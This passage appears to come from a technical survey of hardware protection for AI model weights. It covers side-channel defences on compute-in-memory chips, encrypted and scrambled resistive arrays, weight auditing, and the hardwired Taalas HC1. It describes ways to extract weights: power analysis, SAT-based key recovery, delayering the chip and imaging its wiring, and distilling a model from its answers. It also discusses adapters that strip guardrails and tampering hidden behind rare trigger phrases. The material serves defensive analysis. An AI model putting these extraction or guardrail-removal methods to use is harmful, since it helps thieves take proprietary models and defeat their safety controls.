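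The energy that protection adds also looks smaller next to the energy needed to fetch weights. At 0.89 TOPS/W, the 140 billion operations for one token from a 70-billion-weight model would use about 0.16 joules, compared with 0.01 joules without protection. Reading the same weights from HBM, at 4 bits each, would take about 0.85 joules by Ma and Patterson's figures. A protected array that held the entire model could therefore use less energy for its matrix arithmetic than a GPU uses just to read the weights for a single user. A GPU that serves many users at once spreads the energy of each read among them, which would reduce or reverse this advantage.

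Other ways to hide the weights may take fewer resources. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2026) tested two in *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*. The first uses balanced and disguised signal paths and takes less area and time. The second also deals with glitches, the brief false signals inside a circuit, and protects better against advanced attacks. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2026) studied binary networks, whose weights have only two values, in *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators*. They found that keeping the number of ones and the number of changing bits constant, and duplicating circuits to even out the power, worked better than a traditional method that pairs every signal with its opposite.

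### A million measurements

The MIT team tested the finished chip in two ways. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a secret value, predicts how much power the chip would draw if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with measurements. The guess that fits best is probably correct. The second test, TVLA, is more sensitive and checks for any statistical link between power and data, even one nobody knows how to exploit. Neither test broke the protection after more than a million samples.

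That is a fairly good result. An earlier attack in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) needed 100,000 power traces to recover nine weights from an unprotected accelerator. Ashok and colleagues also gave the attacker an unusually clear signal in their test, and expect the protection to last significantly longer in normal use.

But the test stopped at a million samples, and nobody knows how many an attacker would need. Someone who owns the device can keep measuring for weeks, and at 80 MHz the chip goes through a million clock cycles in about an eightieth of a second. The developers of the 2023 accelerator reported a limit of 55 million samples for the sensitive test, although an actual attack had still failed after 200 million. A test with only a million samples would not detect a leak of that size.

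The two tests also don't cover every attack method. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who buy a device identical to the victim's, record its power use on known data, and train a neural network to recognise the patterns. These attacks need less data from the victim's device, and one recovered some information from a protected converter chip. Splitting bits also doesn't protect against someone who opens the package and probes the cells directly, because anyone who reads all three shares can combine them.

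The model's structure probably remains visible as well. Splitting values hides the data, but a large layer still takes longer than a small one. An auditor could perhaps use these timing differences to check from outside that a device runs a model with the declared structure. They would not show whether the weights were the approved ones, and a thief could measure them too.

### XOR-CIM: decrypting during the multiplication

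The MIT chip decrypts the weights before it calculates with them. *Secure XOR-CIM Engine* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), from a team at Georgia Tech, proposes leaving the weights encrypted in the SRAM. The team's design, XOR-CIM, adds up the products as analog signals and then converts the sums to digital numbers.

To encrypt a weight, the developer XORs its bits with the bits of a key, so wherever the key bit is 1, the cell stores the opposite of the correct bit. An SRAM cell holds both a bit and its opposite, one on each side. XOR-CIM gives each cell two control lines instead of one, and a small circuit combines the input with the key bit to select the side holding the correct bit. The array can therefore decrypt and multiply in the same step while still working on many rows at once.

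Someone who copies the SRAM gets only encrypted weights. However, the analog sums still depend on the real weights, so encrypting the SRAM doesn't by itself stop an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption.

XOR-CIM also gives the developer more control after delivery, because the device has to download the model again each time it starts. *Reliability and Security of Compute-in-Memory Based Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Huang, 2022) describes a protocol in which the server authenticates the chip before sending the model. The developer can refuse a chip that a customer has reported stolen, or send a corrected model. But the device can't start without a connection, and a chip that stays switched on can keep using the old model.

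The key is the weak point. If every weight had its own random key bits, the chip would have to store a key as large as the model. Sharing key bits among several weights saves space but makes the key easier to guess. Small weight values are usually much more common than large ones, so an attacker can count how often each encrypted value appears and match the counts to the expected pattern, as in breaking a simple letter-substitution code. Huang tested this attack and measured how close the guessed key came to the real one when several weights shared it.

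Huang used simulated 28-nanometre circuits to compare XOR-CIM with ordinary compute-in-memory and with a near-memory design. The near-memory design has to read out and decrypt the weights before it can multiply, while XOR-CIM avoids this separate step. Huang concludes that the protection and the protocol add little energy, delay or area to the complete system, but this conclusion depends on encrypting only part of the network. Partial encryption stops a thief from using the copy straight away, because an incomplete model gives poor answers. It may not stop a thief who has enough data to retrain the missing part.

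### From small networks to language models

Huang's complete system ran ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, roughly 6,000 times fewer than a 70-billion-weight language model. The MIT chip has an area of 1.06 mm², excluding the connections at its edge, and its designers mention using it for speech recognition and image processing. Neither result shows that the protection would work at the scale of a large language model.

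The arithmetic could probably be scaled up. With 8-bit inputs, the protected MIT circuits perform 10.2 billion operations a second, so one copy would take about 14 seconds per token. About 660 copies could match the 48 passes a second that an H100's memory allows. Together they would occupy roughly 110 mm², much less than the area of a large AI processor.

Storage capacity is the main obstacle. At 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 35 GB, about 150 times what a Groq chip can hold. Cerebras's wafer could hold them, but a protected array that stored all three shares of every weight would need 105 GB, more than two wafers can hold. Adding logic to the cells would reduce capacity further. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FSDB*, also identify low memory density as a weakness of SRAM compute-in-memory, and combine SRAM with denser read-only memory to fit larger networks on a chip.

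A designer could instead keep most of the weights in external DRAM and load them into a protected array a piece at a time. This would lose most of the advantage of keeping weights in SRAM, because the weights would cross the memory bus on every pass and the chip would have to decrypt all 35 GB each time rather than once at start-up. At 48 passes a second, it would have to decrypt about 1.7 TB a second, using circuits that also have to hide their own power use.

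## Weights in resistive arrays: memory that persists and cannot be read back exactly

SRAM arrays can multiply by the weights they hold, but they take up a lot of space and lose the weights when the power goes off. Resistive memory cells are smaller and keep their contents without power. A device that uses them can start immediately, without loading a file, which suits battery-powered devices that spend most of their time in sleep mode. But the weights also remain in a stolen device. Each cell stores a physical quantity that shifts over time, so an inspector who reads the weights twice can get slightly different numbers.

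### Storing a weight as a resistance

In an RRAM cell, voltage pulses move defects, such as gaps left by missing oxygen atoms, through a thin insulating layer. The cell conducts well when the defects line up into a path and poorly when the path breaks. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly when its atoms are disordered. Pulses of current heat the material to switch it between these states. Researchers often call both kinds of cell memristors.

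The multiplication is easiest to follow with the conductance *g*, which is the inverse of the resistance. When the chip applies a voltage *v*, the cell passes a current of *g* × *v*, and the currents in a column add up on their shared wire:

*current* = *g*₁*v*₁ + *g*₂*v*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*v*ₙ

The conductances are the weights and the voltages are the inputs. Suppose two cells have conductances of 30 and 50 microsiemens, and the chip applies 0.2 volts to the first and 0.1 volts to the second. They pass 6 and 5 microamperes, so the wire they share carries 11. All the columns work at once, so a larger matrix takes no more time if it fits in the array. A conductance can't be negative, so many designs use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other.

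The chip then has to convert each current into a digital number. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, simulated an array of 128 × 128 one-bit cells in which the converters took up nearly three quarters of the area and used more than half the energy. An 8-billion-weight language model with 8-bit weights would need 3.9 million such arrays. At the simulated size, they would cover about 27,000 square millimetres, as much as 30 or more large processors. (The paper gives the area of one array in square millimetres, evidently a slip for square micrometres.)

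Cells that store several bits would save space. Maruccia, in *RRAM hasn't delivered yet*, describes a design from the University of California, San Diego with eight stacked layers and 64 resistance levels per cell. Its designers are still trying to make it hold data for longer and at higher temperatures. It is not ready for large language models, and companies are starting with smaller tasks. According to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026), TetraMem has tested the first chips of a new analog RRAM design and expects to provide samples in the second half of 2026, for uses such as audio processing, wearable devices and sensors.

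### Why decryption is so expensive

Because the weights don't fade, a thief can start reading them months after stealing the device. *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems* (Zou, Du and Kvatinsky, 2022) suggests that a thief could read the weights through the connectors on the circuit board or the ports on the chip. Probing single cells is harder, because the cells are so close together that a probe may damage neighbouring ones. Huang and colleagues consider the digital output of the converters an easier target. To program a cell, the manufacturer writes a value, reads it back through an accurate converter and corrects it until it is close enough. A thief who taps that converter can collect individual weights.

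As with near-memory chips, ordinary encryption would stop the array from multiplying correctly. The chip could read the weights out, decrypt them and multiply elsewhere, but it would lose the benefit of computing in the memory. It could also decrypt the weights and write them back into the array, but this is slow. Writing an RRAM cell takes about 100 nanoseconds, according to *SNNGX* (2024), a paper on protecting networks that communicate in short pulses. If a chip could write 1,024 cells at a time, as the paper assumes for its comparison, writing back a decrypted 8-billion-weight model in one-bit cells would take about 6 seconds. The model would then sit in the array unencrypted, and a thief who cut the power could take as long as they needed to read it.

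Writing also wears the cells out. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical lifetime of 1 million to 10 billion writes per cell. *Guarder* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that programming analog cells is partly random, so the stored weights are imprecise and conventional encryption doesn't work well. A cipher needs every bit of its input to be right, and analog cells return only approximate values.

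### Encrypting 20 weights per layer

Cai and colleagues avoid most of the writing by encrypting very few weights. They calculate each weight's gradient, which is how quickly the network's errors would grow if the weight changed slightly. They pick the 20 or 30 weights per layer with the largest gradients and shift each by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the errors. The key lists the positions and directions, and the chip decrypts the weights by shifting them back. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with about 100 layers, the key would have roughly 2,000 entries of at most 30 bits each, or less than 8 KB in total.

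They tested the method in software on four image classifiers:

| Network | Most weights encrypted per layer | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 69.75% | 0.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 76.13% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-101 | 20 | 77.38% | 0.14% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 71.59% | 0.82% |

The images fall into 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. If the shifts are small enough, the changed weights stay within the normal range for their layer, and a thief can't find them by looking for unusual values.

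The chip decrypts each layer just before using it and re-encrypts it afterwards, so most of the model is always encrypted. Only the first layer causes a noticeable delay, about 1 microsecond with RRAM and 4 microseconds with phase-change memory. Zou and colleagues object that a thief could use power measurements to tell when a layer is in use, then cut the power and read that layer unencrypted. Exposing one layer at a time slows the theft but does not prevent it.

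The wear is a more serious problem for language models. Each pass writes the same cells twice, once to decrypt and once to encrypt. At 48 passes a second, the most an H100's memory allows for a 70 GB model, a cell that survives 1 million writes would fail in about three hours, and one that survives 10 billion would last a little over three years. Cai and colleagues suggest either spreading the writes across the memory or using the method for occasional tasks, such as unlocking a phone by face recognition.

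### Calculating with rearranged weights

Other designs leave the stored weights scrambled and adjust the inputs or outputs to match. The chip doesn't have to rewrite any cells, and the array never holds the correct weights.

Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures*, do this for binary networks, in which every weight and every value passed between layers is +1 or −1. If the key inverts a row of weights, the chip also inverts the input to that row. Two minus signs cancel, so the result is correct:

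| | Weights | Inputs | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| Second row inverted | +1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |

The key can also swap rows, or invert and swap columns, in which case the chip corrects the outputs instead. The key, like the MIT chip's, comes from a physically unclonable function.

Rajendran and colleagues tested a three-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was 96.74% with the key. Without it, accuracy fell to between 7.66% and 13.3%, about the same as guessing among ten digits, even when the key protected only one layer. The researchers estimate that the extra circuits, which select and invert signals, add less than 1% to power consumption.

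Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, propose a similar scheme for analog arrays. A keyed circuit sends each input to a different row by swapping inputs in groups of three. For a 128-row array, the circuit allows about 2¹⁰⁹ keys and needs 2.34% more transistors. They also add two watermark columns, which hold a known pattern instead of weights. The owner can check the currents from these columns to show where the array's contents came from. The watermark might help in court, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the other columns.

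In a circuit simulation of a 256 × 128 array, the two mechanisms together increased power by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%. Rahman and Burleson used MNIST images as inputs, but with fixed, untrained weights chosen for the simulation. Their test therefore measures the overhead but does not show how well a stolen copy would work.

OmniGuard, a design from Peking University, protects the weights both on the chip and on their way to it. According to RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard*, it shuffles individual bits in the array, so that someone who reads the cells gets scrambled values. It shuffles them with a Benes network, a circuit of small switches that each pass two signals straight through or swap them. For 128 signals, 13 columns of 64 switches can produce any order. Outside the chip, OmniGuard encrypts the weights with AES, and the cipher also runs in an RRAM array.

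RRAM-Info reports overheads of 5% in energy and 3% in area, and a speed-up of 1.33 to 4.38 times, but does not name the baseline. It attributes the speed-up to running AES in RRAM instead of in a separate digital circuit. The comparison is therefore probably with other protected accelerators, and does not show that OmniGuard makes an unprotected chip faster.

Another approach, like XOR-CIM, hides the correct bits among wrong ones. UC Riverside's *Data-Centric Hardware Security* describes an RRAM array that stores each true bit beside a dummy bit and uses a key to select the right row. This doubles the memory elements needed per bit.

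### An inaccurate copy is not a secret one

The accuracy tests show that a thief can't use the copied weights in another machine straight away, but they don't show that the weights are secret. The data stored under these schemes reveal much more than well-encrypted data, which reveal nothing useful without the key.

Sparse encryption leaves the most weights intact. ResNet-101 has about 44 million weights, so changing 2,000 leaves more than 99.99% of them correct. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that the encrypted copy is still informative. They made slightly altered images designed to fool the real network. Images made with the correct weights cut ResNet-101's accuracy from 77% to 24%, and those made with the encrypted weights still cut it to 60%. The researchers present this as a successful defence, and it is a large improvement, but they accept that the encrypted network partly preserves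 the original's characteristics.

They also tested whether an attacker could find the changed weights by recalculating the gradients. The 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer would include only 14% of the changed weights in ResNet-101, but 41% in VGG-16. However, calculating these gradients requires labelled images, and an attacker who has those could continue training the copy until it worked again, without knowing which weights were wrong.

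Inverting or swapping whole rows of binary weights also preserves exactly how often any two columns agree. If the key inverts a row, both columns' weights in that row change sign, so they still agree if they agreed before. Swapping rows changes only where the agreements occur. A thief can therefore count them and learn which of the layer's neurons respond to similar things.

The thief needs data to retrain the copy. A device with its key inside answers correctly for whoever holds it, so the thief can feed it examples and record the answers. Zou and colleagues note that an authorised user can do this without limit. For a language model, the thief can also train on plentiful public text. These papers mostly assume that only the developer has data, which is a weak assumption.

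Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that a little training may be enough to restore accuracy. When they ran a small image classifier on simulated chips with inaccurate converters, its accuracy dropped sharply, but one or two passes through 50,000 training images brought it back to about 91%. Repairing 2,000 changed weights could be similarly easy, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Rajendran and colleagues tested an attack in which the thief retrains the model.

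Designing a protection scheme to lower a stolen copy's accuracy can weaken secrecy. Huang and colleagues found that shuffling a single layer with their own scheme pushed accuracy below 20%, so they recommend protecting only one layer, which saves chip area. But a thief then gets every other layer correct and has only one to repair.

The scheme does handle the key better. The device downloads it from the developer's server at each start and keeps it in SRAM, so the key disappears when the power goes off. Someone who steals a device that is switched off can't query it for training data, and the developer can withdraw the model by refusing to send the key again. A paying customer can still query the device and can keep using it while it stays on.

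Zou and colleagues describe another defence against queries, in which the weights degrade with use. The chip reads its cells at a higher voltage than necessary, so each use shifts the resistances a little and accuracy soon falls. Only authorised users can restore the weights. In principle, a developer could use this to let a model expire. However, restoring the weights causes extra wear on the cells, and the method doesn't help if a thief reads the cells before the weights have degraded.

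Some attacks recover the key itself. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes CiMSAT, which treats the scrambled array as a logic problem and searches for a key that explains its behaviour. CiMSAT's developers tested it on 176 versions of 14 protection techniques. It undid 90% of the versions within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day, and the recovered networks again classified MNIST digits and small photographs accurately. These were small tasks, and a large model might take much longer. Still, the result shows that a large number of possible keys, such as 2¹⁰⁹, is not very reassuring, because it only rules out an attacker who tries the keys one by one.

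Scrambling can still be useful. If a developer scrambled every layer of a large language model and the thief couldn't find the key, repairing the copy might take a large share of the original training. Measuring how much data and computing power the stolen copy saves over training a model from scratch would be a more useful test than measuring its accuracy.

### What power measurements reveal

Most of what researchers know about power leaks in resistive arrays comes from simulations. Besides the leaks of layer types and sizes mentioned earlier, Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated attack in which an attacker measures power use to learn how strongly a network's errors respond to its inputs. The attacker could use this information to design inputs that the network misclassifies, without seeing the weights or the training data.

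Sapui and Tahoori (2024), in *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, simulated an attacker who could choose the inputs and measure the power, and tested the crossbar array separately from the circuits around it. The crossbar alone showed no detectable leak after a million measurements, but the converters leaked detectably within 7,000 and the complete system within 8,000. Duplicating the comparators in the converters to balance their power use removed the detectable leak for at least a million measurements, but increased power consumption by 50.25%.

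Research has found that more reliable cells leak more information through their power use. A large difference between high and low resistance makes the stored values easier to tell apart, but it also makes their effect on power use clearer. This creates a conflict for a developer who wants accurate readings for an audit and little leakage to a thief.

Sorrentino and colleagues point out that measurements on manufactured chips, with real noise and changing temperatures, are still scarce. Noise could make a real chip leak less than a simulation predicts, and effects missing from the simulation could make it leak more.

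### Why an exact hash fails

An auditor who wants to check an analog array has to deal with several sources of error. Programming leaves each cell slightly off its target, and electrical noise changes the value a little at every reading. The conductance also drifts. In phase-change memory, it falls roughly as a small power of the time since programming. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, the conductance after *t* days would be:

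*g*(*t*) = *g*(1 day) × (1/*t*)⁰·⁰⁵

After 30 days, a cell's conductance would be 16% lower than after one day. The chip can correct for the average drift by scaling its results, but the cells don't all drift at the same rate.

A neural network can tolerate a good deal of imprecision in its stored weights. In 2020, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM programmed an image classifier with 361,722 weights into a phase-change chip, using two cells per weight. With corrections for drift, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 93.5% for a day.

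A hash matches only if every weight reads back exactly as its approved value. If one weight in 100,000 reads differently, a model with 8 billion weights has about 80,000 mismatches. For the hash to match nine times out of ten, the error rate would have to be about one in 76 billion weights.

This problem mainly affects cells with many levels. If a cell stores only one bit, its two states can be far enough apart to read reliably, and error-correcting codes can repair occasional mistakes. An auditor could then hash the corrected bits. But the correction happens after the weights leave the array, while the multiplication uses the uncorrected cells, so the hash could match even when some weights in use are wrong.

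### What an auditor could check instead

The simplest alternative is to hash the digital file before programming it into the chip. This gives an exact match and fits with the hash-based logging available on digital chips. But the hash only identifies the file that somebody intended to load. The auditor has to trust the equipment that programmed the chip, and can't use the hash to detect later changes to the stored weights. Sorrentino and colleagues describe NeuroHammer, a simulated attack that repeatedly accesses some cells to heat their neighbours, and that flipped 70% of the targeted bits with fewer than 10,000 accesses.

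A checksum column can detect changes while the chip is working. In its simplest form, each cell in the extra column holds the sum of the other weights in its row. The column's output should then equal the sum of the other outputs, whatever the input:

| | Column A | Column B | Checksum column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Row 2, input 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Output | 8 | 11 | 19 |

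If the 3 drifts to 4, the outputs of A and B add up to 21 and the check fails. But if an attacker changes the 3 to 4 and the 5 to 4, the outputs are 10 and 9, which still add up to 19. Multiplying the columns by secret numbers before adding them, as SecNDP does, would make this attack harder. Noise limits the check with or without the secret numbers. If the errors are independent, the sum of 128 columns has about 11 times the noise of one, so the auditor has to allow a wide margin. Rahman and Burleson's watermark columns are easier to read, but an attacker could change every real weight without affecting them.

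An auditor could also read out all the weights and accept any reading within a tolerance band around the approved value. This catches large changes, but the auditor must decide how many readings outside the band to accept. An audit that allowed 80,000 exceptions would easily miss 2,000 deliberate changes, which can be enough to ruin an image classifier if they are well chosen, as sparse encryption shows. Allowing fewer exceptions means widening the band, which lets an attacker shift many weights slightly, much as ordinary retraining does. The auditor also needs a complete copy of the weights and a way to read the array, both of which would be useful to a thief.

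An auditor can test the model's behaviour without reading its weights. The auditor sends the device a secret set of questions and checks whether the answers are close enough to those of the approved model. If tampering affects one answer in 1,000, then 3,000 random questions have a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer. But they would almost certainly miss a change that only takes effect when a question contains a rare phrase. An auditor who can't read the array exactly would do best to hash the file when the chip is programmed, use checksums to look for later damage, and repeat the behavioural test regularly. A careful attacker might still get a small change past these checks.

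### Giving every chip its own weights

Huang and colleagues use the differences between chips as protection. Small manufacturing variations make each chip's converters misread currents in their own way. To compensate, the manufacturer runs training images through the finished chip, calculates in software how the weights should change, and programs the new values into the array. The resulting weights suit only that chip's converters.

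They simulated this with VGG-8, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. The tuned network was about 91% accurate on its own chip, compared with about 92% in software. When they copied its weights to other simulated chips, accuracy fell to between 40% and 70%. They deliberately chose a converter with larger errors, because the copies would have worked too well with a more accurate one.

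This hinders somebody who wants to manufacture cheap clones, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the thief still obtains the weights and could sell them as software. A thief with training data could also retune the copy for another chip, as the manufacturer did. The copy is a good starting point because its accuracy of 40 to 70% is much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Tuning also removes the auditor's common reference. If a developer ships 1,000 tuned devices, they hold 1,000 different sets of correct weights, and none has the same hash as the original model. Storing every approved version of an 8 GB model would take 8 TB. The developer could hash each version after tuning, but the auditor would still need a way to tell a legitimate adjustment from a malicious one, since both consist of many small changes to the weights. If the chips drift and need tuning again, each update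 creates another version to approve.

Zou and colleagues add that retraining a model for every device may take too long to be practical. Retraining would be especially expensive for a language model with billions of weights. The factory would also need training data, which the developer may want to protect as carefully as the weights.

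## Weights built into the wiring: the Taalas HC1

Taalas, a Toronto company that started in 2023, stored a complete language model in the metal wiring of a chip called the HC1, which it announced in February 2026. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Unlike the cells in a resistive array, metal wiring doesn't drift, and nobody can rewrite it, including an attacker who reaches it.

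heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 covers 815 mm² and has about 53 billion transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes it with a 6-nanometre process. Taalas designed it for this one model, and it can't run any other.

### How wiring stores a weight

A factory builds a chip in layers and prints each layer's pattern by shining light through a stencil called a mask. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the layers above form the metal wires that connect them. Mask ROM stores data in the pattern itself. A connection at a certain point can mean 1 and a gap can mean 0, so a weight of 5, or 101 in binary, could be a connection, a gap and another connection. The weights are in place when the chip leaves the factory and stay there without power.

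Fixed weights can also make multiplication easier. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, so each input has eight possible products. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the chip has to multiply every input by 4,096 weights. A chip could calculate the eight products once for each input and use the wiring for each weight to select the right one. Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 merges storage and arithmetic on one chip, but he doesn't describe the circuits.

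The HC1 has fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting those in its arithmetic circuits and working memory. SRAM normally needs six transistors to store a single bit, so storing 8 billion 3-bit weights in SRAM would take 144 billion transistors, nearly three times as many as the HC1 has.

Taalas rounded the model's weights to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to fit them on the chip, where they take up between 3 and 6 GB in total. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The next generation, the HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

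Taalas measured the HC1 at about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user in its own laboratory. With the same model, heise online gives about 230 for NVIDIA's H200 and 1,936 for Cerebras. No independent measurements existed when heise online wrote its report, but when it tried Taalas's public chatbot, it got almost 16,000 tokens a second, so the claim seems credible. If each token takes one pass through the weights, an ordinary processor would need at least 51 TB/s of memory bandwidth to match the HC1, more than twice what NVIDIA gives for Rubin. Taalas also says that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power.

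The chip also has some ordinary memory (SRAM), which holds working data, such as the key-value cache, and small sets of changeable weights called adapters.

### A chip for another model

Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers to make a version for a different model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The blogger falkai (2026), in *AI baked into silicon*, says these are metal layers, so the transistors underneath stay the same. Taalas can therefore reuse most of the design and most of the masks, which are expensive to make.

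Bajic writes that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Manufacturing and testing would take additional time. The HC1 appeared more than a year and a half after Llama 3.1, but that gap doesn't show which account is right, because Taalas had to design the entire chip first.

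Larger models need several chips. The HC2 is meant for models with about 20 billion weights, so a 70-billion-weight model would need four HC2s, or nine chips like the HC1. Each chip would need its own wiring because it would hold a different part of the model. The chips would have to exchange intermediate results, and a thief could record this traffic, as they could with Groq's chips.

AMD, which makes processors and GPUs, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026), and on 17 November that the purchase was complete (*AMD-Aktie*, 2026). Neither announcement gave a price. AMD's quarterly report lists it as about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Up to about $1.4 billion of this depends on certain conditions, so the guaranteed part may be only about $1.5 billion. Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup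 Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) gives the total without mentioning the conditions.

AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. The company hasn't said which products will use it or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*.

### Weights that nobody can alter

An attacker who takes over a server with an HC1 can't change the base weights, which are built into the wiring. Attacks that flip bits in DRAM or alter resistive cells by heating them don't work on metal connections. A sudden change in voltage could still corrupt a calculation, but the weights would remain correct for the next one.

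Tampering with the base weights therefore has to happen before or during manufacture. Taalas has to round the developer's weights and convert them into a layout for the two layers, which the factory uses to make its masks. Altering the file at any of these stages would put the same change into every chip. The developer can hash each file, but rounding and conversion change the data, so a hash of the original weights can't verify the later files. At each step, someone has to check that the new file still represents the approved model.

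An auditor can also test the finished chip by comparing its results with those of a software copy that uses the same rounded weights and calculations. If the chip's arithmetic is fully digital, the results should match exactly, so the test can be stricter than it could be for a noisy resistive array. The HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day for the test, but the software copy would probably be slower. As with resistive arrays, the test could miss a change that only a rare phrase triggers. For stronger evidence, the auditor could take a few chips apart and compare their wiring with the approved design, although this destroys them and assumes that the factory made the others with the same masks.

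The developer can't correct the base weights either. If users discover that a model on a phone or server gives dangerous instructions, its developer can send out a new file. With a hardwired model, the developer has to make new chips, which would take at least two months by Taalas's account, and then persuade owners to swap them, though owners who like the old model can keep it.

The only way to erase the model is to destroy the chip. Cutting the power or erasing a key leaves the weights recoverable, because the wiring that stores them is permanent and readable. Discarded and resold chips still contain the whole model.

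falkai argues that safety testing has to be thorough before a manufacturer puts a model into millions of chips, because there is no second chance afterwards. Commercial pressure may not help. falkai also points out that a company selling consumer devices may not mind an outdated model, since it gives customers a reason to buy the next device.

### The part that can still change

Bajic says that customers can fine-tune the HC1's model with low-rank adapters (LoRAs). An adapter leaves the wired weights *W* alone and adds a small correction to their result:

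*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Matrix *A* reduces the inputs to, say, 16 numbers, and matrix *B* expands these to 4,096 corrections. The result is the same as if the developer had changed *W* to *W* + *BA*. Together, *A* and *B* have only 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Adapters of this size for all the large matrices in Llama 3.1 8B's layers would have about 42 million weights, or 84 MB at 16 bits each.

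A developer could use an adapter to correct some faults without replacing the chip, for example by training it to make the model refuse a certain kind of request. However, the faulty model is still in the wiring, and anyone who can remove the adapter gets it back. falkai warns that an attacker could also use the memory that holds adapters to remove a model's guardrails, and that a method for doing so would spread once someone had found it.

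falkai expects this to be harder than fine-tuning an openly released model, since the attacker first has to hack the chip's memory. That depends on who controls the adapters. Bajic presents them as a feature for customers, and a customer who can load any adapter doesn't need to hack anything. An adapter is less flexible than full fine-tuning, but people commonly use adapters to change how open models behave, so the restriction to small corrections is probably weak protection.

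The chip could instead accept only adapters that the developer has signed, and refuse to run without one. Bajic's post doesn't mention such a check. The key that verifies signatures could be built into the wiring, where no attacker could replace it, but the developer couldn't replace it either if the matching signing key leaked. The chip would also have to reject old adapters, or an attacker could reload one with a known flaw. It would therefore need to keep a version number while powered off, and the wiring can't store a number that changes.

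Adapters need the same protection as weights on other chips. The machine has to load the adapter into SRAM at every start, and an operator can copy it during loading if it isn't encrypted. This matters to a developer who adapts a public model and wants to keep the changes secret, because hardwiring protects only the base model, which anyone can already download.

The adapter's small size is, however, convenient for inspection. The base weights can't change, so once an auditor has confirmed the type of chip, a log only has to record which adapter the machine loaded and when. A hash is enough to identify the adapter.

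### Reading the weights from the chip

A customer with an HC1 has no weight file to copy. The chip doesn't load its base weights at start-up, and it has no HBM or memory bus that carries them while it runs, so a bus probe would not record them. A thief would probably have to read the wiring to get the exact weights from the chip.

Hobbyists have done this with older mask ROM, recovering programs from game consoles by dissolving a chip's package, photographing the memory through a microscope and translating the pattern into bits. Those memories were tiny compared with the HC1's, and their features were large enough to see with ordinary light. The HC1's wiring is too fine for that, so the thief would need an electron microscope or something similar. Commercial laboratories have such equipment and take modern chips apart layer by layer for companies that want to study a competitor's design.

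The amount of imaging doesn't seem prohibitive. With pixels 10 nanometres wide, an image of one layer of the HC1 would have about 8 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 10 million pixels a second would finish in a little over nine days, and using several microscopes would shorten that. Preparing the chip is probably harder, because the thief has to remove the layers above evenly, across an area nearly 3 centimetres wide. A mistake would ruin part of the pattern, but the thief could read that part from another chip, since all chips for the same model have the same wiring.

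Taalas's method of changing only two layers between models would also help the thief. If nothing else differs, those two layers contain all the information about the weights, and a thief who knows the general design can ignore the others. The thief also has to find out which connection belongs to which weight. The HC1 could be useful for this because Meta has published the weights of the model wired into it. Someone could compare the published weights with the wiring, work out the arrangement, and then apply it to a chip of the same generation that held a secret model. A few misread weights would probably do little harm to the copy.

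The thief would get only the rounded weights, which are less accurate than the developer's originals. But the physical barrier has to fail only once for the weights to become an ordinary file that anyone can copy.

Stealing the design files may also be easier than taking chips apart, and it could be much cheaper, because a thief would only have to copy a few gigabytes from one company. The layout of the two layers is itself a digital copy of the weights, and the companies involved need to keep it for as long as they make the chip. TSMC needs the layout to manufacture the chip, and Bajic writes that Taalas relies on outside partners to keep its team small. A developer with a secret model would have to trust employees at all the companies that handled the layout, and now at AMD.

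A buyer can imitate the model without reading any weights, by training another model on the chip's answers. The imitation wouldn't be exact, but it might be good enough. The buyer can run the chip continuously to collect answers, without the limits an online service can place on how much each customer generates.

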